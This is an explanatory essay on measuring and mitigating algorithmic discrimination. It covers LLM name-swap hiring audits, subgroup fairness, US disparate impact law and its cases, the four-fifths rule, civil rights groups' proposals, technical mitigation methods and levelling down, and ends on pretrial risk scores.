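Fair-housing organisations have long sent pairs of testers with similar finances but different races to ask about the same home. Researchers do much the same with invented CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which CVs with distinctively white names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to large American companies found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers.

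Auditors now use such pairs to test language models. For each of 6,006 real job advertisements, Gao and colleagues created four pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names. They asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, invited only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all 24,024 pairs. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole.

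An average gap near zero does not establish counterfactual fairness, because decisions in favour of different groups can cancel out in the average even though each one matters to a candidate. Each of the newer models, including the four with no clear gap, gave different answers within at least 547 pairs (2.3 per cent). Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since a model might also respond differently to two white names. Comparing pairs of white names would help to separate the effect of race from the effect of changing the name.

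Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five newer models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned tests showed a difference between groups after they corrected for the number of comparisons, although small effects remain possible. A candidate's place in the list affected the ranking about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

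When four identical applications carried different names, the models always ranked them equally and usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. Equal ranks are correct for identical applications, so they do not prove that the models had a hidden preference. But an obvious test may reveal little about how the models behave in real use, so Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some tests by mixing stronger and weaker applications. They found no reliable difference there either.

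A badly designed test can also make a model appear biased. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between two CVs, one comparison produced a selection ratio of 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties.

CVs convey identity through more than names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, varying names, pronouns, memberships and descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five models they tested gave the male versions higher average salary estimates, by 1 to 2.8 per cent. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was clear, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptions explained the rest, and a test that changed only names would have missed their effect. Whether that part of the gap is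 sex discrimination depends on whether a hypothetical change of sex should also change such descriptions, so the philosophical objection matters in practice.

The most important limit of the name-swap test is that it keeps the rest of the CV the same. Suppose a screening tool rejects everyone who has taken a career break of more than a year, and that 10 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women have taken one. The tool passes the test because swapping a woman's name for a man's leaves the break in place, but it still rejects three times as many women as men.

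### Small and overlapping groups

An audit that checks race and sex separately can miss people whom a system disadvantages because of both. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Black applicants | 130 of 200 (65%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
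| Total | 300 of 600 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |

The model satisfies demographic parity between women and men and between Black and white applicants, but a Black woman's chance of an interview is less than a third of a white woman's or a Black man's. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a system accepts every Black man and white woman and nobody else. Such a result can occur without anyone planning it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports later experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which common methods for improving fairness often equalised results for single characteristics but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of them.

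Subgroup fairness applies a group criterion to many combinations of protected characteristics at once. It cannot cover every possible group, because the people a system misjudges form a group, and no imperfect system could be fair to that group. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to groups that a chosen set of rules can define from protected characteristics. Even then, the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are added, and finding the worst-treated group can be computationally hard. Their method alternates between an "auditor" that searches for the largest violation and a "learner" that adjusts the model to reduce it.

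The gap between each group's rate and the overall rate is weighted by the group's share of the population, partly because small groups provide less evidence. Black women are 11 per cent of the applicants in the table and fall 30 points below the overall rate, which gives a weighted gap of 3.3 points. White men are 44 per cent of applicants and fall 7.5 points below the overall rate, which gives the same weighted gap. An auditor who thinks the Black women's treatment is much worse should therefore look at the unweighted gaps too.

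Small numbers also cause false alarms. If a fair system gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of an interview, a group of ten applicants will get two interviews or fewer about 5.5 per cent of the time. An auditor who checked 20 such groups could expect to find about one with a result that low by chance. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and show how large a disparity must be for the data to reveal it.

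*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which extends calibration to many overlapping groups. In the earlier example, a score of 30 per cent was right for women and for men but wrong for students and non-students. A multicalibration algorithm would find this error, raise the students' scores to 50 per cent and lower the non-students' to 20 per cent. It would then check the groups again, because correcting one group's scores can introduce errors in another's.

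Hu objected that only a perfectly accurate algorithm could be calibrated for every group. Multicalibration avoids this problem because it requires calibration only for sufficiently large groups that a chosen kind of computation can identify from the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can make an existing score multicalibrated without reducing its overall accuracy. Error rates may still differ between groups, and any bias in the recorded outcomes remains.

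Companies were slow to adopt multicalibration, partly because developers had to list the groups by hand. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed for very large systems, and Meta now uses it in hundreds of models. However, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantees of standard multicalibration apply only to groups that someone specified or that the algorithm's search found.

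## Disparate impact as the working definition of civil rights groups

American civil rights organisations mostly define algorithmic discrimination by the legal doctrine of disparate impact instead of a fairness metric. The lawyer Chiraag Bains gives the usual version in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), a paper for the Leadership Conference: a system is unlawful if it looks neutral but in practice harms people who share a protected characteristic, unless it serves an important interest and no less discriminatory design exists. Courts applied this doctrine to written job tests long before they applied it to software.

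Civil rights groups favour the disparate impact standard partly because a claim of disparate treatment usually requires proof of intent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied without success for more than 100 jobs through screening software from Workday. He sued the company for race, age and disability discrimination. The Leadership Conference recounts that a federal judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

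With a legal test, the groups also do not have to choose one metric for every use. Under the doctrine, a disparity only starts an inquiry, so they need not claim that a particular statistic must always be equal. This resembles Fleisher's view that fairness criteria provide evidence of unfairness rather than define it.

### A rental score in three steps

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a North Carolina power company. The company required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for all but its lowest jobs. These requirements had nothing to do with the work, and they excluded far more Black applicants, whom the state's schools had long disadvantaged. The court held that a lack of discriminatory intent did not excuse them. Congress wrote the doctrine into the main employment law, known as Title VII, in 1991. Courts use roughly the same three steps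 under several other laws, including the one on housing:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that another practice would serve that purpose with a smaller disparity.

A case against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, illustrates disparate impact. Mary Louis, a Black woman, had paid her rent without fail for 16 years when she was refused a flat because of her SafeRent score. She had a housing voucher, under which a public authority pays on average about 73 per cent of the rent directly to the landlord, but the score did not properly account for it. A tenant with an income of $1,500 a month would therefore appear unable to afford a rent of $1,500, although the tenant's share would be about $405. Black and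 Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of vouchers.

SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million, so no court worked through all three steps. Suppose that 200 Black and 200 white people apply to a landlord who uses a similar score. It rejects everyone with a voucher. Of the other applicants, it accepts 70 per cent of the Black ones and 80 per cent of the white ones, because their average credit scores differ:

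| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| With a voucher | 80 | 20 |
| Without a voucher | 120 | 180 |
| Accepted if the score ignores vouchers | 84 (42%) | 144 (72%) |
| Accepted if the score counts vouchers | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |

The gap between 42 and 72 per cent would satisfy the first step. At the second step, the landlord could argue that rent has to be paid and that tenants with low incomes miss more payments. At the third, a rejected applicant could answer that a score that counted vouchers would predict payment at least as well and let the landlord accept many more Black tenants, and the landlord would probably lose.

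The corrected score still accepts fewer Black applicants. If credit scores predict unpaid rent, and no equally predictive measure produces a smaller gap, the landlord may keep using them. Disparate impact differs from demographic parity because the second step permits any inequality the defendant can justify. Someone who thinks the credit gap itself results from past discrimination may find this unsatisfactory.

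How much inequality the law permits depends on how strictly courts read "necessary". The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted, accept data showing that a test predicts important parts of job performance. A model trained to predict performance ratings will often meet that standard because it was built to predict them, even if managers' prejudices distorted the ratings. The third step, which asks whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, then matters most.

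Disparate impact caused a dispute at Upstart, whose model prices student loans. After criticism from campaigners, Upstart appointed a law firm as an independent monitor, which found versions of the model with smaller racial disparities. Upstart refused to adopt them because they predicted repayment less accurately. The monitor replied that the loss of accuracy was too small to matter in practice, and that the law requires a company to switch to an alternative model when it is likely to meet the company's business needs equally well.

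Researchers also disagree about who should look for alternatives. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that a model is not "necessary" if a reasonable effort would turn up an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. This would move much of the third step into the second, so the companies that make and use a model would have to search. Fagan (2025) would leave the burden on plaintiffs. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or the model, so the rule on who has to search could decide many cases.

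### The four-fifths rule and its blind spot

The first step is to determine whether a gap between groups is large enough to require justification. The best-known method is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines. The rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of a disparity that the employer must justify. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to withdraw the guidelines, although *National Law Review* reports that other agencies could still apply them.

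The imaginary benefits office flags 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Not being flagged is the favourable result, so the rule compares the 60 per cent of A with the 80 per cent of B who are not flagged. The ratio is 0.75, and the office fails the test. It would fail even if it never made a mistake, as it would under demographic parity.

Now suppose the office has fewer inspectors and flags only 4 per cent of A and 2 per cent of B. It clears 96 per cent of A and 98 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.98, and easily passes the four-fifths rule. Yet it investigates people in A twice as often. If it flagged nobody in B, it could investigate 20 per cent of A and still pass. The agencies wrote the rule for hiring, where the rate that matters is the share of people who get the job. When a decision causes a rare harm, such as a fraud investigation, an auditor should compare the rates of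 harm as well.

The ratio also does not account for sample size. An employer who hires three of 1,000 men and two of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and typically look for a disparity that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the office screens ten people from each group and clears six in A and eight in B. If everyone had the same 70 per cent chance of clearance, a gap at least this wide would still arise about 46 per cent of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, chance would not be a plausible explanation for the gap.

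A significance test can detect a disparity that the four-fifths rule misses. If the office flags 40 of 1,000 people in group A and 20 of 1,000 in group B, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 per cent of the time. If it flags people at the same rates but each group has only 200 people, the counts are eight and four, and chance would produce such a gap about 30 per cent of the time. A small office could therefore treat group A just as badly without the test being able to show it.

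In very large samples, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, as when a company accepts 50.2 per cent of a million men and 50 per cent of a million women. For gaps that pass the four-fifths rule, the guidelines' test is therefore whether they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and practical significance is a matter of judgement. When samples are small, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the selection procedure elsewhere.

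The guidelines also leave a gap for software that handles only one stage of hiring. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not examine its parts. An algorithm that rejects too many women could go unexamined if interviewers later favoured the women who remained.

### What the groups want before and after use

Most of the groups' proposals aim to find disparities without waiting for a lawsuit. In a July 2026 letter to a House Democratic commission, the Leadership Conference (2026) called for a federal law that would make both developers and users of AI liable for disparate impact. In its January paper, it had urged states to pass such laws. *AI Civil Rights Act*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, promotes a bill of the same name, H.R. 6356, which was introduced in Congress in December 2025 and has not passed.

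The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025), which campaigns against housing discrimination, set out its demands in a letter to the White House science office. Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and justice, set out its own in *Letter to DOJ re: AI Executive Order* (2024), which it wrote with nine other groups.

| | Before use | During use | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership Conference | Impact assessment and search for alternatives | Bias testing and audits, with no stated timetable | Companies and independent auditors |
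| AI Civil Rights Act | Evaluation of likely harm, then a certificate that disparate impact is unlikely | Impact assessment every year | The company first, then an independent auditor if it finds harm or a plausible risk |
| National Fair Housing Alliance | Bias audit and impact assessment | A further audit and assessment | Independent auditors |
| Upturn | Search for a less discriminatory model | Regular testing and further searches | Companies, with government able to run its own tests |

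These positions overlap, and the groups often sign one another's letters. The Leadership Conference signed the Alliance's, and the Lawyers' Committee signed Upturn's. The groups differ mainly on who decides that an audit is necessary, what the public sees and where the data come from.

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) requires a company to bring in an independent auditor only if the company's own preliminary evaluation finds that harm is plausible. Otherwise the company sends a record of its reasoning to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. This is in tension with the Lawyers' Committee's own argument that internal checks are not enough. The Alliance would require an outside audit of every high-stakes system.

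The Alliance also wants results published by protected characteristic, whereas the bill requires a public summary and lets companies remove trade secrets. Upturn puts more emphasis on the data needed for testing. Many companies do not know their applicants' race, so Upturn wants regulators to make them collect such information. In separate comments to a federal agency, Koepke and Yu of Upturn also asked for guidance on how to infer it.

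The bill's legal test goes further than Title VII's in several ways. It defines disparate impact as an "unjustified differential effect", with no numerical threshold. An alternative only has to be able to serve the company's interest with less differential effect. The bill does not expressly require it to be equally accurate, which would help someone in the position of Upstart's monitor. Courts would also presume that an algorithm is a single practice, so a rejected applicant would not have to identify which part of it caused the disparity. The bill also protects source of income, so a tenant like Louis could complain about the treatment of vouchers without first linking it to race.

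The bill's main duties might not apply to a public agency that runs its own model, such as a benefits office. The bill covers companies that build algorithms for governments, as well as decisions about government benefits, but it defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an algorithm for a commercial act. Upturn (2023) argued that federal agencies should themselves have to search for less discriminatory algorithms, and the Alliance would make federal funding and contracts conditional on human oversight and a means of redress.

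The Leadership Conference's plan and the bill both rely partly on the FTC for enforcement, but the FTC has given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Both would also let states and individuals sue.

### Does the doctrine encourage quotas?

Critics argue that employers who fear a lawsuit will hire by race to avoid statistical disparities. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, makes this argument at length. It points out that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so an employer can seldom be sure of avoiding a claim.

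Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. Almost all those who scored high enough to be promoted were white, and none were Black. The city said it feared a disparate impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed.

Bains reads the case differently, arguing that New Haven lost because it never properly checked whether the exam was related to the job or whether a better one existed, and so had no strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. Bains adds that courts require a significant disparity, that a justified practice may continue, and that Title VII itself bans quotas. Many algorithms also do not choose between competitors. For example, a model that estimates house values can stop undervaluing homes in Black neighbourhoods without taking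 anything from another applicant.

These replies show that the law does not require quotas, but the Justice Department's complaint is about incentives. Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. It could pass the four-fifths rule by hiring four more women because of their sex, which might cost less than a study proving that its test predicts performance. Hiring them for that reason would be illegal but could be hard to detect.

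The opinion would remedy this by weakening the second step, so that a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose. Employers would then have less reason to balance their numbers across groups, but also less reason to replace a test that excludes people needlessly. The legal arguments do not settle which effect would be larger, which is an empirical question.

### Are algorithms too opaque, or easier to test than people?

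Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, reject another objection, that the doctrine cannot cope with systems nobody outside the company can inspect. They describe a near-consensus among scholars that algorithms make civil rights law harder to enforce, and argue the opposite. Courts cannot see inside a hiring manager's mind either, and they developed disparate impact to deal with such hidden decision-making. An investigator needs only a model's inputs and outputs to measure a disparity.

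Civil rights groups think disparate impact doctrine suits algorithms better than it suits human decision-makers. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager's judgement varies with mood and fatigue. Investigators can also rerun an algorithm with altered inputs to measure what an alternative would change. Finally, an algorithm is a single process, while a person's decision mixes stated criteria with habit, workplace culture and unconscious bias.

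Two cases illustrate the advantage. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Walmart on behalf of about 1.5 million women, because thousands of managers had used their own discretion and the women could not identify a common practice. In Mobley's case, the judge described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" and in May 2025 provisionally allowed other older applicants to join his age discrimination claim.

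The argument is strongest for the score itself. If recruiters see a score and then use their own judgement, some of the old difficulty returns. Kim and Eisler also expect a company that cannot explain its model to struggle in the second step. This is less certain, since a court may accept evidence that a model predicts performance even if nobody knows how it does so.

They accept that few such lawsuits have succeeded, and blame a lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler therefore propose three ways to uncover disparities before asking for new anti-discrimination rules:

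- Investigators could send invented applications to a system.
- Employers, lenders and landlords could report their algorithms' results by protected characteristic.
- Regulators could demand the combined results without seeing the source code.

Pairs of invented applications that differ only in a name would not be enough to measure disparate impact, because they miss the effect of neutral rules such as rejecting anyone who has taken a career break. Measuring it requires results from real applicants, or from invented applicants who resemble the real ones as a group.

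Reporting would supply those results. Kim and Eisler modelled the idea on the annual reports in which American employers list their staff by race, ethnicity and sex. But according to the Associated Press's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), the EEOC voted on 8 December 2026 to end the reporting requirement, which covered tens of thousands of companies.

Better detection would also create a new legal problem. A developer may have to consider race or sex when redesigning a model to correct a disparity, and Kim and Eisler warn that American courts are increasingly hostile to decisions based on either.

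## What bias mitigation changes

People use "bias mitigation" for almost any response to a disparity. A data scientist might alter the training data, a lender might look for a different model, and a regulator might make a company stop using its system. All three could truthfully say they had reduced bias, but the effects on applicants would be very different.

Technical methods for mitigating bias differ in when the developer intervenes. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) divides them into methods that change the data before training, the training objective, or the predictions and thresholds after training. All three types usually require information about protected characteristics, though at different stages.

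### Reweighting the training data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to train models on records that past discrimination had distorted. One example was an employment bureau whose clients had favoured white men for senior posts. Their method, which the City of Amsterdam later tried on a welfare model, leaves every record unchanged but makes some count for more in training. A record from group g with outcome y has this weight:

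weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g and Y = y)

The top line of the fraction is the share of records that would combine this group and outcome if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share. In the paper's example, five women and five men apply for jobs, and employers hire two of the women and four of the men:

| | Actual records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
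| Women rejected | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For hired women, the weight is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5. The weighted records show a hiring rate of 60 per cent for both sexes, and the developer trains an ordinary model on them. The developer must know each person's sex during training, but the finished model can be used without it. The method is meant to produce demographic parity but does not guarantee it.

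Reweighting suits records in which the gap results from discrimination. In the imaginary benefits office, it would make the data look as if 30 per cent of claims in each group contained errors. If the real figures are 40 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, the model will learn to underestimate the risk in group A and overestimate it in group B. A developer therefore has to decide how far to trust the records, and the worldviews that Friedler and colleagues described differ on this question.

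A different problem arises when the data contain few reliable borrowers from one group. The model will mostly fit everyone else and may wrongly reject more of that group. Ma and colleagues add synthetic records to make up the shortage. They choose the amounts that most reduce the gap in true positive rates between groups while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit.

### Adding a constraint during training

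Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the smallest errors. A developer can add a limit, for example that selection rates must not differ by more than five percentage points. One way to enforce it is to look for the model with the lowest value of:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ sets how much a gap counts against a model. Suppose model X is wrong about 10 per cent of people and has a gap of 20 points, while model Y is wrong about 12 per cent and has a gap of 5 points. If λ is zero, X has the lower, and therefore better, score. If λ is 0.2, X scores 10 + 4 = 14 and Y scores 12 + 1 = 13, so Y is better. If the gap still exceeded the limit, the developer would raise λ and train again.

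The method can limit gaps in selection rates, to approach demographic parity, or gaps in error rates, to approach equalized odds. It cannot reconcile conflicting criteria. Elzayn and Goldin found that reducing one kind of gap often enlarges another. The developer needs protected characteristics for the training records, but the finished model can run without them. A model that stays within the limit on those records may exceed it on new applicants, so the developer also has to test it on fresh data.

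### Setting a threshold for each group

The method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds and equal opportunity works on a finished score, with no retraining. Imagine a lender whose credit score works better for group A than for group B:

| Cut-off score | A: reliable borrowers accepted | A: defaulters accepted | B: reliable borrowers accepted | B: defaulters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
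| 700 | 70% | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| 650 | 80% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| 600 | 90% | 45% | 70% | 35% |

With a single cut-off of 650, the lender accepts 80 per cent of reliable borrowers in group A and 60 per cent in group B. It can achieve equal opportunity by using 700 for A and 600 for B, so that 70 per cent of reliable borrowers in each group get a loan.

Equalized odds also requires the lender to accept the same share of defaulters in each group, but with these cut-offs it accepts 20 per cent in A and 35 per cent in B. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomizing some decisions. The lender could lower A's cut-off to 600 and accept seven in nine of the people above it, chosen by lottery. It would then accept 70 per cent of reliable borrowers and 35 per cent of defaulters in A, the same as in B, but it would be deliberately ignoring some of the information it has about applicants in A.

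This method requires the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision. If the groups are races, two applicants with the same score may get different decisions because of their race, which in the United States exposes the lender to a claim of disparate treatment.

American lenders are often cautious about who can see data on race. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who work on or around lenders' anti-discrimination programmes. Many described a strict separation between the staff who build models and those who may see data on race. One engineer said that modellers were told to change a model but could not see the analysis of its disparities, so they did not know how to fix it.

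### Searching among equally good models

A developer can also leave the training method alone and compare the models it produces. Training usually involves some chance, such as which records the developer sets aside for testing, so repeating it can produce models that are about equally accurate but accept different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. The developer can measure each finished model's disparity and pick the model with the smallest one, using protected characteristics only for the measurement.

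This is one way to search for a less discriminatory alternative, the subject of the third step in a disparate impact case. Black and colleagues argued in 2024 for a legal duty to search for such alternatives, writing that they exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million models on public data about incomes, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 per cent between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. Choosing the model with the smallest gap would therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was one type of mortgage model, where it might have reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent. However, each experiment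 used only 3,000 records, and the larger datasets that lenders use would probably produce models that differ less.

The next model might always be better, so a developer needs a reason to stop. Hays and colleagues propose stopping when the expected reduction in disparity is no longer worth the cost of training another model. The developer cannot know that expected reduction, but can calculate an upper limit for it. After t models, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most:

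1 − ((t − 1) / 0.05 + 1)^(−1 / (t − 1))

After 61 models, the chance that the next one improves on the best so far is about 11 per cent. If the best model has a gap of 4 percentage points, the next can reduce it by at most 4 points, so the expected gain is below 0.45 points. After 1,001 models, the expected gain is at most about 0.04 points. The gains in the experiments shrank faster, to hundredths of a per cent per model after about 60 models.

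A company could show this calculation to a court as evidence of a reasonable search. But the calculation covers only repeated runs of one training procedure, so a rejected applicant could still argue that better data or different inputs would have reduced the disparity.

How much accuracy a company must give up is less clear. According to Hays and colleagues, the US housing department said in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some added cost would not rule out an alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition will work and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

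Lenders differ widely in how they look for fairer models and how much performance they will give up for them. Most of those described to Black, Bogen and colleagues remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few train thousands of models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the original. Others accept no loss in performance. One interviewee found that refusal inconsistent, because a lender might let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it for other reasons.

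Executives usually make the final choice, and some interviewees described searches meant mainly to satisfy government examiners. Since the interviews, the federal consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact from its lending rules, so lenders may now have less reason to search.

Because of multiplicity, individuals also have a complaint that group statistics do not reveal. A rejected applicant might have got the loan under another equally accurate model. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes proposals to combine the predictions of many models, or to choose one at random, so that nobody's prospects depend on an arbitrary choice. Choosing at random would rule out deliberately picking the least discriminatory model.

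### Levelling down

Suppose hospital software detects 90 of every 100 cancers in group A and 70 of every 100 in group B. The hospital could equalise the rates by ignoring 20 of every 90 cancers the software detects in A. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, without helping the other group, is called levelling down.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) generally rejects levelling down because it takes something valuable from one group and gives no direct benefit to the other. The paper allows two possible justifications: valuing equality above everything else, or expecting indirect benefits later. For instance, a hospital that had to give everyone the worse service might try harder to improve it, but it would ignore some patients' cancers in the meantime.

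No hospital would knowingly do this, but an ordinary correction can have a similar effect without anyone noticing. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 populations in which 13.5 per cent of a minority and 10 per cent of the majority had a condition. These were the results of reweighting, with the majority's figures worked out from the published gaps:

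| | Before reweighting | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Minority cases missed | 30.7% | 36.8% |
| Majority cases missed | About 41% | About 39% |
| Gap | 10.3 points | 2.1 points |

About three quarters of the reduction in the gap came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a report that gave only the accuracy and the gap would make the reduction seem to have no downside.

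Reweighting was not pure levelling down, because the majority gained something. In effect, it moved missed diagnoses from the majority to the minority. The minority made up a fifth of the population, so among 10,000 people the model would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority.

This happened because reweighting shifts each group's predicted risks towards the average base rate, which depends mostly on the larger group. In these simulations it cut the odds for people in the minority by about 23 per cent. Someone with a real risk of 55 per cent would get a prediction of about 48.5 per cent and fall below the 50 per cent threshold. Ionescu and colleagues point out that reweighting could instead correct an error if one group's recorded base rate were too low because doctors had failed to diagnose many of its members.

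*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) discusses rules that avoid needless levelling down, such as setting a maximum level of harm for every group or minimising errors for the worst-off group. The hospital could require its software to detect at least 85 per cent of cancers in each group, which would mean improving detection for B without changing it for A. Such rules are harder to apply when resources are scarce. If a council has 100 places on a training course, giving more to one group leaves fewer for the others.

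### When the population changes

Every correction depends on the data the developer had at the time. The lender's cut-offs of 700 and 600 gave equal opportunity because 70 per cent of reliable borrowers in each group met them. Suppose a factory closes and many people in group B fall behind on small bills, which lowers their credit scores, although they would still repay a loan. If only 55 per cent of reliable borrowers in B now score at least 600, a gap of 15 percentage points has opened between the groups without any change to the lender's rules.

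Some changes violate one criterion but not another. If more people in group B became unable to repay, but reliable borrowers and defaulters there kept the same spread of scores, the error rates would stay equal. But the lender would accept a smaller share of B, and more of its loans to B would go unpaid. The gap would return for a lender that had corrected for demographic parity, but not for one that had corrected for equal opportunity. Either lender would have to keep measuring its results by group to know whether its gap had returned.

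### What counts as a remedy

Legal settlements use the idea of mitigation even more broadly. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, reviewed 15 American legal actions, including these four:

| Company | Alleged problem | Agreed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Delivery of housing advertisements discriminated by race and sex | A smaller gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it |
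| Allstate | Credit scoring made insurance dearer for minority customers | A new pricing model |
| SafeRent | Tenant scores disadvantaged people with housing vouchers | A change in how the system treats voucher holders |
| Rite Aid | Facial recognition wrongly identified shoppers as thieves, especially women and people from ethnic minorities | A five-year ban on using the technology |

Meta's remedy is the easiest to measure, but people who see a housing advertisement equally often may not have an equal chance of getting the home. Allstate's remedy could have improved its prices, but the settlement documents do not describe how Allstate developed its new model, so outsiders cannot judge how much it helped. SafeRent's remedy addresses vouchers but does not necessarily affect gaps due to credit scores.

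Different parties want different things from bias mitigation. A company's data team may be satisfied with a smaller gap between groups, and a lender's lawyers with a documented search for less discriminatory models. Upturn wants companies to adopt those models, while Ben Green would also change what happens to people who receive high scores.

The ban on Rite Aid's facial recognition system requires no choice of fairness criterion. It stops the system's false accusations for every group, but it also ends whatever theft prevention the system provided. That loss may have been small, since the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single image of a suspect in one five-day period.

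## Groups that reject some systems whatever the metric

Some advocacy groups want public authorities to stop using certain systems altogether, even if those systems pass every statistical test of fairness. Their argument has four main premises:

1. The records a model learns from show what officials did, such as whom the police arrested, and may say little about how people behaved.
2. An investigation, a curfew or a night in jail harms people even if they have done nothing wrong.
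3. This harm falls mostly on people who have little power to refuse or complain.
4. A good result on a fairness test makes a system look legitimate, which helps officials keep it.

Equal error rates will not satisfy someone who accepts all four premises. But the premises do not show that people would be better off without the system. Judges, caseworkers and police officers would still have to decide whom to detain or investigate, and they might decide less fairly.

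### Predicting arrests before trial

Many American courts release defendants who can pay money bail and jail those who cannot. Reformers promoted risk scores as a replacement. One of these, the Public Safety Assessment, estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. The assessment's developer used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

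In July 2018 more than 100 organisations published a joint statement against replacing money bail with pretrial risk scores (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which developed one such tool, agreed that the tools should be transparent, reduce racial disparities and be independently tested regularly, but replied that a score only gives judges information, which they are free to ignore.

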